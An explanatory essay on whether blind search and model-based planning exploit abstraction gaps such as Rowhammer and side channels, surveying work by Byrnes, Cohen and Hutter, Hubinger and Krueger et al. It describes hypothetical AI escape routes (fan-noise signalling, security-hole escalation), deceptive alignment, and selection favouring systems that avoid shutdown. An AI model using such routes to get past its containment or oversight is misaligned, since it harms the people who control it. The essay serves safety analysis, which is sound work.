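# Do blind search and model-based planning exploit abstraction gaps differently?

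## What abstraction gaps, blind search and model-based planning are

In the mid-1990s, a genetic algorithm at the University of Sussex designed an electronic circuit by testing candidates on a real chip. Thompson reports in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that the finished circuit distinguishes a low tone from a high one, and that it relies on a few cells with no wire leading to its output. These cells probably affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which no designer had put into a model of the circuit. A chess program, by contrast, compares moves by working out the positions they lead to, and those positions contain only pieces and squares. A voltage disturbance in the memory chip that holds the positions could change the result of a game, but the program cannot take voltage into account when it compares moves.

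An abstraction gap is a difference between a real system's behaviour and the simplified description of it that people or programs use. An exploit is a behaviour that scores well because of such a gap and not by the intended route. Blind search produced the Sussex circuit. It varies candidates and keeps or strengthens those that score better, without representing why they do. The chess program is a model-based planner, which predicts the outcomes of possible actions and chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the contrast between the two holds in general and how much protection it would give if it did.

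### Gaps at different levels

In the digital description, a logic gate outputs 0 or 1. A real gate, as Thompson explains, is a small group of high-gain transistors, so its output voltage is usually at one of two extremes, which engineers read as 0 and 1, though it can also fall in between. To keep the digital description accurate, designers avoid many ways of connecting gates. A circuit that ignores their rules still works in some physical way, but logic no longer predicts what it does.

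Arithmetic also has gaps, because programmers write as if the machine handled all real numbers when it handles only a finite set of them. In the usual 64-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the format can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1 and the machine rounds it down to 10¹⁶. Tests can have gaps too. Someone who wants a program that sorts lists may write a test that checks only whether each item in the output is at least as large as the one before it, which a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

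Some abstraction gaps let information through side channels, which are physical routes, such as timing or radio emission, that the formal description omits. According to Gruss, a computer-security researcher at Graz University of Technology, measuring how long a memory access takes becomes a side channel only when someone uses the measurement to infer something else, such as when somebody presses a key. Side channels can also carry information into an AI system's own model of the world. The blog post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* mentions the race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two computations finishes first. That order depends on the hardware, so the result brings information about the hardware into a computation that formally receives nothing from it.

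Rowhammer, a physical fault in memory chips, comes up repeatedly in this debate. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Every access to a row raises and lowers the voltage on a wire that runs along it. When a program repeats this fast enough, bits can flip in physically nearby rows (Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues, *Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Wordline Voltage*, 2022). *GPUHammer* (2025) attributes the flips to charge leaking from the neighbouring cells. A program that only accesses its own memory can therefore alter data that it has no permission to touch. According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, attackers can use this to read private data, gain privileges or bring a service down. Newer, denser chips need fewer accesses before a bit flips. Manufacturers have added error-correcting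 codes and a mechanism that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours before bits flip, but researchers have found access patterns that evade the tracking. The fault is more than ten years old and remains unsolved. *GPUThor* (2026) demonstrates attacks on the memory of graphics processors that flip up to 23,500 times as many bits as earlier attacks on such memory, and concludes that error correction does not make these processors secure.

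### How the four searches work

Thompson's evolutionary run began with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string set the switches in a 100-cell square in one corner of the chip. A computer loaded the strings onto the chip one at a time and, for each, played ten half-second tones in shuffled order, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each tone, and the score was the size of the difference between the readings for the low tones and those for the high ones. The program then copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and filled the other 49 places with offspring. It chose parents by rank, so that the top string produced, on average, twice as many offspring as the median one. It recombined parents with probability 0.7 and changed an average of 2.7 bits per string. The program repeated this process for 5,000 generations.

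The procedure varies strings, measures a voltage on the real chip and stores fifty strings. It does not record why a string did well, and this nearly made the experiment fail. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a plain wire from input to output received a small positive score. The population stayed stuck on this useless solution until Thompson calibrated the score so that a bare wire received zero.

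Trial-and-error reinforcement learning varies actions where evolution varies designs. In a simple form, which researchers call model-free because it predicts nothing about the world except reward, the program stores one number Q for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest Q and sometimes a random one, receives a reward r, and updates the number:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

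Here α is a small step, say 0.1. If an action's Q value starts at 0 and the action brings a reward of 1 every time, the value rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and the program takes the action more and more often. (When rewards arrive late, r also includes the estimate for the next situation, and large systems store the weights of a neural network instead of a table.) *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a 2021 blog post, gives the example of a robot that at first moves a motor at random and, if a reward follows, will probably move it again. The update depends on the size of the reward but not on its origin, so a reward from a faulty sensor raises Q exactly as much as a reward of the same size from doing the job.

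Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, gets by without trying variations. A network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. The computer runs the chain forwards on an example and computes an error E. Then it works backwards from the error, multiplying together the derivatives of the operations along the way, which calculus supplies, until it has the derivative of E with respect to every weight w. Each weight moves a small step η in the direction that reduces the error:

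w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

Numerical differentiation finds the same derivatives by brute force. It changes one weight by 0.00001, runs the network again, records how the output changes, and repeats this for each weight. With a million weights, this takes 1,000,001 runs, according to *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, while backpropagation takes one forward and one backward pass.

Nudging and backpropagation give the same results as long as the machine behaves as described. But nudging measures what the machine actually does, including its faults, while backpropagation differentiates the formulas. Backpropagation varies weights, measures an error on data and stores the weights, as a blind search might, but it takes the direction of each change from a description of the program. The label "blind" therefore fits it poorly, even though nothing in the method represents the world outside the program.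 Evolution strategies, which train the same networks, fit the label much better because they perturb all the weights at random, measure the scores and move towards the perturbations that did better.

A planner uses a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from the agent's own actions. These models can be simple. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus includes the maps, character positions and inventory inside a video game, and the model that Alan Turing's 1949 chess program updated after every move. From the present state s, the planner predicts the state M(s, a) that would follow each possible action a. It then takes the action with the highest V(M(s, a)), where V is the value that the agent gives to a state. A chess program repeats the prediction many moves ahead and assumes that the opponent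 will reply well.

Until the planner acts, all of this happens inside the model. The planner varies imagined actions, measures their predicted values and stores M and V. The real outcome affects planning only later, and only if the agent uses it to correct M. A represented gap is one that M contains, so M predicts different results for actions that use the gap and actions that do not. The chess program's M does not contain the gap in the memory chip, but the M of a planner that models memory chips could.

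### Planners as parts of the world they model

Planning is usually messier than it is in chess. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees and acts on it only through the screen and controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head, so choosing well means finding the best input to a function. Emmy acts in the real world. She is inside the environment she wants to influence, smaller than it, and made of the same sort of parts. She cannot carry a complete and accurate model of her world, and she has no controller that marks where her influence begins and ends.

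A chess program plans as if it were outside its environment, like Alexei, but it runs inside the physical world, like Emmy. Its computation heats a chip, takes time and fills memory, none of which are moves in the game. Any planner that is part of its world, as Emmy is, has abstraction gaps in its model, because a model that fits inside the agent must leave out most of the world. What the model leaves out depends on design and learning, and may include the agent itself.

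A system can also know about a piece of hardware without knowing that it runs on it. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* imagines a system that reads in the news about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico and never concludes that it is that project. Its model would include the supercomputer but not the effects of its own computation on it. A commenter on the post doubted that anyone knows how to build such a system, because an agent that affects the world predicts the world better if it accounts for its own effects, so a good predictor may well develop a model of itself. If the commenter is right, a planner's model may come to include gaps in its own hardware even if nobody put them in the model.

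### Mixed cases

Blind search and model-based planning are the ends of a range, and most interesting systems lie somewhere between them. A blind process can produce a planner, as natural selection did when it produced people. *Embedded Agency* warns that any search through a space rich enough to contain agents may find one, which then does its own searching. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* repeats an earlier argument that reinforcement learning pushes steadily toward planning. Looking ahead often earns more reward, so if training finds a clumsy planner, it will probably improve it.

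A planner can also run a blind search. Thompson used a genetic algorithm to design his circuit because designing it on paper would have required the coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, at every stage. He worked on another project for the two or three weeks the search took. Blind search can also produce part of a planner. Programmers have evolved the numbers a chess program uses to evaluate positions, and the finished program then plans with numbers that no planner chose. It helps to examine such systems one step at a time and check whether a real or a predicted outcome decides what survives each step.

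### The question in two parts

Whether blind search and model-based planning exploit abstraction gaps differently depends on which gaps each can reach and which it reaches reliably.

A process reaches a gap if it produces, at least once, a behaviour that scores well because of the gap. This can happen by accident. For example, a chess program whose model doesn't include memory chips might happen to access memory in a pattern that flips a bit in its favour. To exploit the gap reliably, the process must return to the exploit more often than it would by chance, and a strong exploiter will also refine it. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* applies much the same test to this bit-flipping effect, known as Rowhammer. If a system finds the effect by chance and then repeats it no more often than chance, it has done so only "accidentally".

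Blind search can also miss a gap that it could in principle exploit, because no series of small improvements leads to it. In earlier experiments, Thompson scored circuits only by whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, and these experiments failed. Selection could not favour slightly better circuits until he measured the voltage finely enough to detect very small improvements. A planner does not need a series of small improvements, because it can work out a long sequence of steps before taking the first, but its model's predictions must favour the steps that lead to the gap.

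## The case that planners can target only the gaps they represent

A planner chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, so a gap that changes none of its predictions gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. The planner may still trigger the gap by accident, but it will not return to it more often than chance, however intelligent it is. Blind search has no such limit because it keeps whatever scored well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed this view in the most detail, first in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* and the discussion below it, and two years later in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. He was looking for a system that would build an excellent model of the world without trying to change it.

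### Repetition and foresight

One commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* objected that evolution has no self-awareness but still produces things that preserve themselves. Byrnes answered by separating two kinds of optimization. In level-1 optimization, a system stumbles on an action with a good consequence and then repeats it. A population of bacteria does this when a random mutation helps and DNA carries it into more of the next generation. In level-2 optimization, which people do, a system takes the action more often than chance from the start because it foresees the consequence.

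Blind search and model-based planning both need some causal route by which an action's consequences lead to the action being taken more often. In bacteria that route is survival and DNA, and in a planner it is prediction. A planner has the advantage that it doesn't need to stumble on the action by chance first. But if its predictions leave out a gap, and nothing else feeds real outcomes back into its choices, it has no such route for that gap.

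Byrnes also distinguishes "Algorithm Land", which contains variables and functions, from the real world, which contains atoms. Every run of a program takes place in both, so a program that sorts a list also switches transistors on and off. But what matters in one usually means nothing in the other. A brilliant chess move is an unremarkable pattern of transistor activity, and a series of memory accesses that happened to broadcast a manipulative radio signal would be meaningless in Algorithm Land. A chess program looks ahead only within Algorithm Land, so a stronger program searches further through chess positions but is no closer to finding the radio signal.

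A program that models the world is harder to classify, because it holds a rough copy of the real world inside Algorithm Land. Byrnes thinks such a program can plan through the real world only if it represents both its own steps ("I wrote 0 into register X") and their consequences (the programmers read the register and change their behaviour).

One could try to remove the second kind of knowledge by filtering the data, but a commenter who had worked for an advertising company doubted this would work. The company had anonymised its customer data to the legal standard, and its staff later found they could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that filtering would be very difficult and proposed removing the first kind of knowledge instead, by keeping information about the system's own processing out of its world model.

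Another commenter put the point in terms of agents. An agent's model has a free parameter for the agent's action, and the agent compares what would happen under different values of that parameter. Writing "I am running on this computer" into a system's memory changes nothing unless the system's predictions vary with that parameter. Similarly, a planner could store everything published about Rowhammer and still not represent the gap, if its model predicts the same result however the planner accesses its own memory.

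### Within the universe and through the fourth wall

Byrnes came to think "self-awareness" was the wrong word. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* instead distinguishes two kinds of consequences that each step of a running algorithm has. Within-universe consequences stay inside the intended algorithm and would be the same if it ran under encryption in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Fourth-wall-breaking consequences pass through the outside world.

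Every algorithm has some fourth-wall-breaking consequences, since the computer running it warms the room. Byrnes therefore defines within-universe processing by the reasons operations happen. An algorithm does within-universe processing if anticipated fourth-wall-breaking consequences don't make any of its operations more likely. He compares incidental consequences to a tornado that a butterfly's wingbeat might cause months later. Even if the wingbeat does cause the tornado, the tornado doesn't explain why the butterfly flapped its wings.

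He gives three examples that show where the line falls.

- A physical robot learns by model-free reinforcement learning. When it repeats a movement that brought a reward, it does so partly because of an effect in the real world. This is fourth-wall-breaking processing, even though the robot has no world model. For Byrnes, "anticipated" covers learned tendencies as well as explicit forecasts.
- A simulated robot runs the same kind of algorithm. Its motors, floor and reward are all numbers in the program, so it does within-universe processing.
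- Some people believe the simulation hypothesis, which holds that our world is itself a computer simulation, and a few of them may act so as to influence whoever runs it. If the hypothesis is true, their brains do fourth-wall-breaking processing, whether or not the attempts succeed.

A system can also learn about itself without leaving its universe. Byrnes imagines a predictor that receives a record of its own internal activity as one more thing to predict. It would leave that universe only if it began performing operations because of their effect on the data it will see next.

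The physical and the simulated robot both learn by trial and error, so the difference between them does not separate blind search from planning. It also does not account for every abstraction gap. A simulated robot that gains speed from a rounding error in its physics engine is exploiting an abstraction gap, but all of its processing is still within-universe, because Byrnes uses the "intended" algorithm to mean the program running without hardware errors. At most, then, the fourth wall keeps a system away from gaps between the software and the physical world, but not from bugs in the software itself.

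### The indifference argument

The claim about planners can be put formally, and in this form it covers gaps of every kind. A planner with world model M gives each action a the expected utility

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability that M gives to outcome o after action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The planner takes the action with the highest EU. Now suppose that two actions differ only in that one of them triggers a gap that M leaves out. M then gives every outcome the same probability after either action, so the two have exactly the same EU. A faster computer or a deeper search would help the planner find the maximum of EU, but it would not make EU depend on the gap.

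If the planner breaks ties between equally good actions at random, it triggers the gap as often as those actions happen to, which may be often. A planner that always takes the first action on its list might trigger a gap every time or never, and one that favours rapid memory access for speed might disturb its memory chips quite often. The argument rules out only choosing an action because of the gap. If engineers repaired the chip, the planner's preferences would not change. Byrnes uses a similar test for trained networks in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, where a weight belongs to a Rowhammer strategy if it would have had a different value in a world where chips lacked the fault.

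Suppose that 1% of action sequences trigger a gap and that the planner picks at random among sequences it considers equally good. Each run then has a 1% chance of triggering the gap. Over 1,000 runs, the planner will trigger it about ten times, and the probability that it never does is only about 1 in 23,000. But the planner never gets better at using the gap, so its chance of triggering it is still 1% on the ten-thousandth run.

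If a selection process starts from the same 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and variants that trigger the gap leave twice as many offspring as the others, the odds double each generation and reach 2ⁿ to 99 after n generations. Triggering variants make up 24% of the population after five generations, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. With an advantage of only 10% per generation, they would need 72 generations to pass 90%. If triggering the gap did not affect the score, selection would not favour it, and neither would the planner.

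It therefore matters whether the process that chooses receives the real effect of a gap or only its predicted effect. Causal influence diagrams can show the difference. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defines them as causal graphs with special nodes for decisions and utilities. An agent has an incentive to observe a variable if learning its value would strictly improve expected utility. The paper gives tests for such incentives, and for incentives to influence a variable, that use only the arrows of the graph. A diagram of the real world may have arrows from memory accesses through a flipped bit to the score. Selection on real scores can exploit this path, but the path is missing from a diagram of what the planner believes.

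The planner's 1% lasts forever only if experience does not change its model. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent that may be wrong about causes. It assigns probabilities to several causal models, takes the action that looks best under them and observes part of the result. The agent is in a steady state when its observations fit its beliefs, even if the beliefs are false. In one example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before every dawn, convinced that the sun would otherwise not rise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never finds out that it is wrong. In another, a governor in colonial India pays for dead cobras, people breed cobras for the bounty, and the number of cobras goes up. The governor's beliefs cannot account for this, so he has to revise them.

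Like the tribe, a planner whose model allows for occasional random memory errors can attribute each accident to noise and carry on at 1%. A planner whose model rules out such errors has to revise its model after the first one. The new model may contain the gap, but Halpern and colleagues show that revision can fail to produce correct beliefs even after infinitely many interactions.

A theorem by Richens and Everitt supports the link between representation and reliable use from the opposite direction, by inferring representation from performance. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a version in which someone changes part of an agent's environment and tells the agent, which responds with a policy. If the policy is close to the best one after every such local change, then the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that bears on its utility. This holds in almost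 all environments that meet certain regularity conditions, and the bound on the model's error shrinks as the policies improve.

An agent might hammer its memory when told that the chip is vulnerable, stop when told that the chip is sound, and adapt just as well to any other change. Anyone who knew this agent's utility function could work out from its behaviour how the fault affects outcomes. The agent must therefore contain that information in some form, though not necessarily in a separate world-model module. A circuit that evolved to fit one chip does not respond to such information, so the theorem does not apply to it.

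### What training rewards

The indifference argument takes the planner as given, but training usually produced that planner, and training is itself a level-1 process that strengthens whatever scored well. Training might therefore build in the use of a gap that the finished system never represents. To rule this out, Byrnes needs a second argument, about incentives during training. By his definition, training gives an incentive for a behaviour if a system without it would score better by doing it a little, and better still by doing it more. He thinks that training by reward often creates such an incentive for real-world planning, and that training a pure predictor does not.

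The reason lies in when the answer becomes fixed. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, learned by guessing the next word of texts that people had mostly written years before. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes calls this postdiction. The answer exists before the system guesses it, so training cannot reward the system for making its guess come true. (A guess might still corrupt the stored answer through Rowhammer, but Byrnes thinks that backpropagation would not reinforce the trick.)

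Byrnes contrasts this with a system that guesses stock prices while people secretly read its expectations. They buy a stock when the system expects its price to rise, which makes the price rise, and do nothing when it expects a fall. Its optimistic guesses therefore turn out right more often than its pessimistic ones, and in time it stops predicting falls. The system has drifted into self-fulfilling prophecy without representing the people who make its predictions come true. Byrnes would tell the system what these people do, so that it can learn the real explanation. Because learning can exploit an effect that the system doesn't represent, his case for predictors depends on keeping their outputs from influencing the answers they train on.

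Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make this condition a design requirement. Their proposed Predictor estimates the probability of statements about the world from a fixed set of data. Its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of using its predictions never feed back into training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The harms they consider would require coordinated errors across many questions, so only a tiny fraction of possible Predictors are dangerous, and no training signal leads toward them.

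Unlike the self-unaware oracle, this Predictor may represent and even forecast the effects of its own answers, but it has no reason to choose one answer over another because of those effects. The proof rests on some large assumptions. One stage of the design has to separate facts from what people merely claim, and Bengio and colleagues specify what that stage must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. They also exclude misuse and honest mistakes, and they note that someone could still build an agent around the Predictor.

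### Imitation learners and the first side channel

Michael Cohen, one of the researchers behind that proposal, had earlier made a related argument with Marcus Hutter in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), which considers programs that learn to predict what a person would do. Cohen and Hutter respond to a worry that they trace to a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The worry is that very good prediction may require decisions about what to think about, so the program might develop a "subagent", a small goal-directed part that makes those decisions. Because more resources would allow better predictions, the subagent might try to gain control over humanity.

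Proponents reply that the subagent needs beliefs about what its actions do, and that two models fit its experience equally well. In Model N, its actions affect only the computation that produces the current prediction. In Model M, they also affect a physical computer on Earth and, through side channels, the world around it. Model N is simpler, so the subagent is unlikely to take Model M seriously.

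Even if a program that imitates people must model the Earth, including the computer, Cohen and Hutter argue that this model includes only the action that the subagent really takes. To choose, the subagent must also predict what would follow from actions that it won't take. For this, Model M needs an extra rule that changes the state of one particular computer to match each option. Physics does not supply the rule, so it makes the model more complex.

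They accept that some computations might break the hardware's specifications and influence the world before a prediction is finished, but they consider a first exploit of this kind unlikely. Before then, they argue, such effects are very unlikely to have appeared by accident, because engineers work hard to make computers robust under normal activity. The subagent would therefore have had no occasion to learn that side channels exist, and no reason to look for one.

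The claim also covers only effects that the subagent can see. All computers give off heat and radio waves, but the subagent learns nothing from these unless some trace of them returns to it. Even so, the argument assumes much more about hardware than the indifference argument does. A planner that does not learn stays at its chance rate, whether that is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Cohen and Hutter's argument requires accidents with visible effects to be so rare that the subagent has probably never encountered one, and this becomes harder to guarantee as memory chips grow denser.

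Cohen and Hutter do not extend this reassurance to planners in general. They regard reinforcement learners and other artificial agents that plan over the long term as a serious extinction risk, and they want regulators to restrict such agents. An agent that acts in the world constantly sees the effects of its actions there, so Model N could not account for its experience.

### What the view concedes

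Byrnes does not think the fourth wall is a perfect barrier, and his third example counts against it. People already model the world, choose actions for their consequences and feel unsure which model is right, so he considers it a small step for them to wonder whether the world has another level and to start acting on the idea, even though nobody trained them to. He suspects the step is larger for a predictor, because nothing in its training or subject matter would lead it to treat its own processing as a cause of outside events. He says in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that this is not a rigorous argument.

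He also describes a stranger route, in which a predictor that models people in detail might model someone who suspects that he lives in a simulation and tries to hack out of it. To predict his behavior, the predictor might run on its own hardware the same operations he would try. Byrnes finds the logic "pretty sound" and is only mildly optimistic that developers can prevent it. Cohen and Hutter's paper contains a partial answer, which is that a program can work out which emails a schemer would write without sending any. But this answer fails if the simulated action is a pattern of memory accesses, because the computer may perform that pattern while simulating it.

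In an exchange below the post, Byrnes says he is much more confident that a system which does only within-universe processing is not dangerous than he is that training a predictor will produce such a system. He calls this second step of his case "really just a low-confidence hunch". His main support for the hunch is that a predictor that couldn't plan in the real world would guess words just as well as one that could, and would probably be simpler. His critics reply that such planning may come automatically with the abilities that prediction requires, and he admits that he isn't certain it doesn't.

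Even a proof of both steps would cover only part of a planner. Byrnes later added a note to *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, his 2019 sequel to the oracle post, saying that the direction no longer excited him. He had come to think that AI with general, human-level abilities would probably need reinforcement learning as well as prediction. He now expects the predictor to be one component of an agent that plans and acts, and he believes the whole agent would be dangerous by default.

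## The case that unrepresented gaps are exploited anyway

The indifference argument is about a single planner comparing its own options. Byrnes's critics mostly don't dispute it, but focus on what surrounds the planner or comes before it. Trial and error, training, and the people who decide which systems to keep all respond to something other than the planner's predictions, and any of them might make exploiting a gap part of the planner's behaviour.

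A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* made the broadest version of this reply. Byrnes had separated "Algorithm Land" from the real world, and the commenter answered that the separation exists only in our models of computers. A learning program might discover memory accesses that flip bits, or operations that make the hardware emit radio waves, and keep using them if they improved its results. Even an air gap and a Faraday cage might fail, because someone could carry a phone past security and the program could learn to pass information to the phone's microphone by varying its fan noise. The commenter also recalled, without a reference, a program that had no information about its rivals but won contests by claiming so much memory that the others on the same machine ran out.

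Byrnes could accept these examples, because he granted that level-1 optimization (stumbling on something useful and repeating it) works through the real world with or without a world model. He doubted that this kind of optimization was unusually dangerous. In the disasters people usually fear, a program overwrites its own reward, seizes the power grid so that nobody can switch it off, and then builds weapons. Random behaviour would almost never produce these steps in sequence. He therefore asked for a scenario in which an AI causes a global catastrophe without using a world model to search for a way to do it.

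### The program that wants zeros

The commenter replied with the example of a program whose only goal is to maximize the number of zeros in memory. It can only read and write memory. After setting every bit it can address to 0, it keeps trying things and happens on a hole in the operating system that lets it write to memory outside its own area. Later it starts using the network interface and finds that certain messages bring back replies full of zeros. The program has no representation of other computers, but it is now attacking them by flooding them with requests. After a few more steps, it has disabled the internet, then all radio communication, and finally it generates enough radiation to kill all life on Earth.

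The commenter admits this takes a lot of luck, but argues that evolution is a similarly simple process and still produced very complex results. How much luck it takes depends on whether partial progress earns any zeros. Suppose a security hole opens only after six particular operations in a row, and the program picks each at random from 100 possibilities. If it earns nothing until all six are right, it needs 100⁶, or a trillion, attempts on average. If each correct operation earned a few zeros and the program kept it, it would need about 100 attempts per operation, or 600 in all.

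The same arithmetic applies to a chain of separate holes. Say the program has a one-in-a-million chance of finding each of three holes. If each hole raises the score as soon as it opens, the program needs about three million attempts. If only the last one raises the score and the program has to get through all three in a single attempt, it needs 10¹⁸. The story is therefore less far-fetched than its length suggests, as long as every step brings in more zeros.

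The program is rewarded for each bit of its own memory that it clears, so it can easily learn to do this from feedback. Exploiting the hole in the operating system brings a large reward once it works, but failed attempts usually bring none, and an operating system often shuts down a program that touches forbidden memory. The program therefore needs luck to get in, but can rely on feedback afterwards. The memory it has just reached may hold the operating system and the program's own code, and setting those bits to 0 would end the search. The commenter concedes that the program needs luck to survive this.

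The network step has a different problem. Replies full of zeros add nothing to a memory already full of them, so the story has changed the goal from holding zeros to receiving them. With the new goal, feedback would reward sending more requests until computers began to crash and stop replying, so the program would do best by keeping them just short of crashing. Feedback would discourage the program from disabling the internet, which would cut off its supply of zeros, and would give it no reason to produce lethal radiation, which would bring in none.

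A program like this could plausibly crash its own machine or clog a network, and it could use a security hole without representing it. But the chain of steps breaks at the point where the program stops getting zeros back. Evolution could build long chains because the organisms at every stage had to survive and breed, so every stage was useful in itself. Another commenter objected that evolution and markets are poor comparisons because both contain agents with goals of their own. The reply was that a process can produce unsafe behaviour without being an agent. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the program would reach the last steps of the story.

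### The simplicity reply

In a comment on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised an objection that doesn't depend on a chain of lucky accidents. He was worried about deceptive alignment, in which a trained model has a goal of its own and performs well in training because that serves the goal. Such a model can get a good score through its ordinary outputs, without corrupting its hardware.

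Byrnes first answered that a system that does only within-universe processing is harmless by definition, since it won't steal computing power or resist being switched off. Hubinger replied that a trained model's goal can differ from what training selects for. Many models may score equally well, and Hubinger expects training to find a simple one. If that model has a goal concerning the outside world, training will produce it even though no outside effect ever improved a score.

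Byrnes then pointed out that he was describing the operations inside the model, regardless of why training produced it. A weight may have its value both because that value makes the model the highest-scoring one available and because it helps to exploit Rowhammer. Hubinger accepted this but turned to Byrnes's argument that training gives a predictor no incentive to act through the outside world. If simplicity can favour a model that does so, the lack of a reward for outside effects does not rule out such a model.

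They then disagreed about whether the simplest good predictor is a planner. Byrnes considered a robot that manufactures widgets. It has to substitute materials, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself, so any model that does the job well must plan in the real world. The simplest such model might combine this planning with a trivial goal, such as turning every pixel of its camera white, and make widgets as a means to that goal. Byrnes found this plausible for the robot. A text predictor doesn't need such planning, and his hunch was still that the simplest one would lack it. Hubinger objected that the planning may add no complexity to a model that already builds predictive models and searches over strategies. Byrnes thought this was probably wrong, and the exchange ended there.

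As a rough calculation, suppose that training favours a model whose description takes L bits in proportion to 2⁻ᴸ. If real-world planning adds 20 bits to a predictor, a model without it has an advantage of about a million to one. If planning adds no bits, that advantage disappears, and training favours the model whose goal has the shorter description. Neither Byrnes nor Hubinger estimated the extra length, and real training follows such a rule only loosely at best.

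Another commenter argued that a good text predictor would have to learn about fourth-wall-breaking consequences anyway, because people write about security exploits and it has to predict what they write. Byrnes agreed that it would learn how other algorithms manipulate people or break into computers, but thought it might never apply this knowledge to its own processing.

If Hubinger is right, training may produce a planner that models the outside world and uses the gaps it finds there. The planner represents those gaps, so its use of them doesn't contradict the indifference argument. But Byrnes's reassurance about predictors would fail, because a system could come to represent and use outside effects that training never rewarded.

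### Selection around the planner

A more direct challenge to the indifference argument is that a planner usually doesn't set its own weights, its tie-breaking rule or the order in which it lists its options. Developers run training many times and keep the best result, companies release some models and drop others, and users copy whatever works for them. They all compare real results, so they can favour a planner for a habit whose benefit its own model doesn't represent.

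Suppose that a hundred planners all leave the same memory fault out of their models. Each predicts equally good results from two sequences of memory accesses, only one of which triggers the fault, and picks whichever comes first on its list. In one planner, the triggering sequence happens to come first, and the fault flips a bit that raises the planner's score. If developers copy the planners with the best scores, they copy this list as well. The choice of the triggering sequence then spreads as a useful mutation would, although no planner predicts any benefit from it.

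Price's equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology, puts this in general terms. If copies inherit a trait exactly, the average of the trait changes in each round by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how often a planner triggers the gap, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance is positive when planners that trigger the gap more often also leave more copies. The equation has no term for what the planners predict, so every planner can satisfy the indifference argument while the population steadily comes to trigger the gap more often.

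A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* described how this could happen to prediction projects. Some projects might happen to have biases that make people less likely to shut them down. These biases would become more common among the surviving projects, even if nobody noticed the effect, and new projects might spread them further by imitating the survivors. Byrnes compared this to camera design, where engineers carry features they like into later models and nobody finds it especially worrying. The commenter replied that cameras don't learn, and that evolution, which is also well understood, produced human intelligence after running for long enough.

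Byrnes's comparison works best for features that engineers can see and judge. If a planner accessed memory in an odd order, they would probably not notice, and they would copy that order along with everything else that contributed to a good score.

### Short-sighted learners in an outer loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether an outer selection process can make learners use a channel that their own learning rule ignores. The channel was the effect of a learner's behaviour on the data it received later. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting its readers better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner would follow it no more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.

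Krueger and colleagues used population-based training (PBT) as their outer loop, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The researchers compared learners with and without this loop and left the inner learning rule and its reward unchanged.

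In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other would have no variance at the next step, making it perfectly predictable. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later. Ordinary gradient descent on the present error ignores the later benefit and pulls the prediction back to 0.

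The other test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent played against its own previous move. It received these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1, so an agent that always defects averages −1/2, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The agents were trained to maximize only the present reward, so they should have defected.

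The learners in both tests almost never used the hidden channel without the outer loop, but they often did with PBT and large populations. Shorter intervals made this more common because selection acted more often, and larger populations made it more likely that some learner would do exceptionally well by giving up present reward. PBT scored the learners only on the last step of each interval, but their earlier behaviour affected how well they could do on that step.

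An outer loop was not always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also ran Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that stores a value for each action, in the prisoner's dilemma without PBT. An agent that rarely changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. Cooperation can therefore look better than it is. When the experimenters gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad defection and started it in the cooperative state, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

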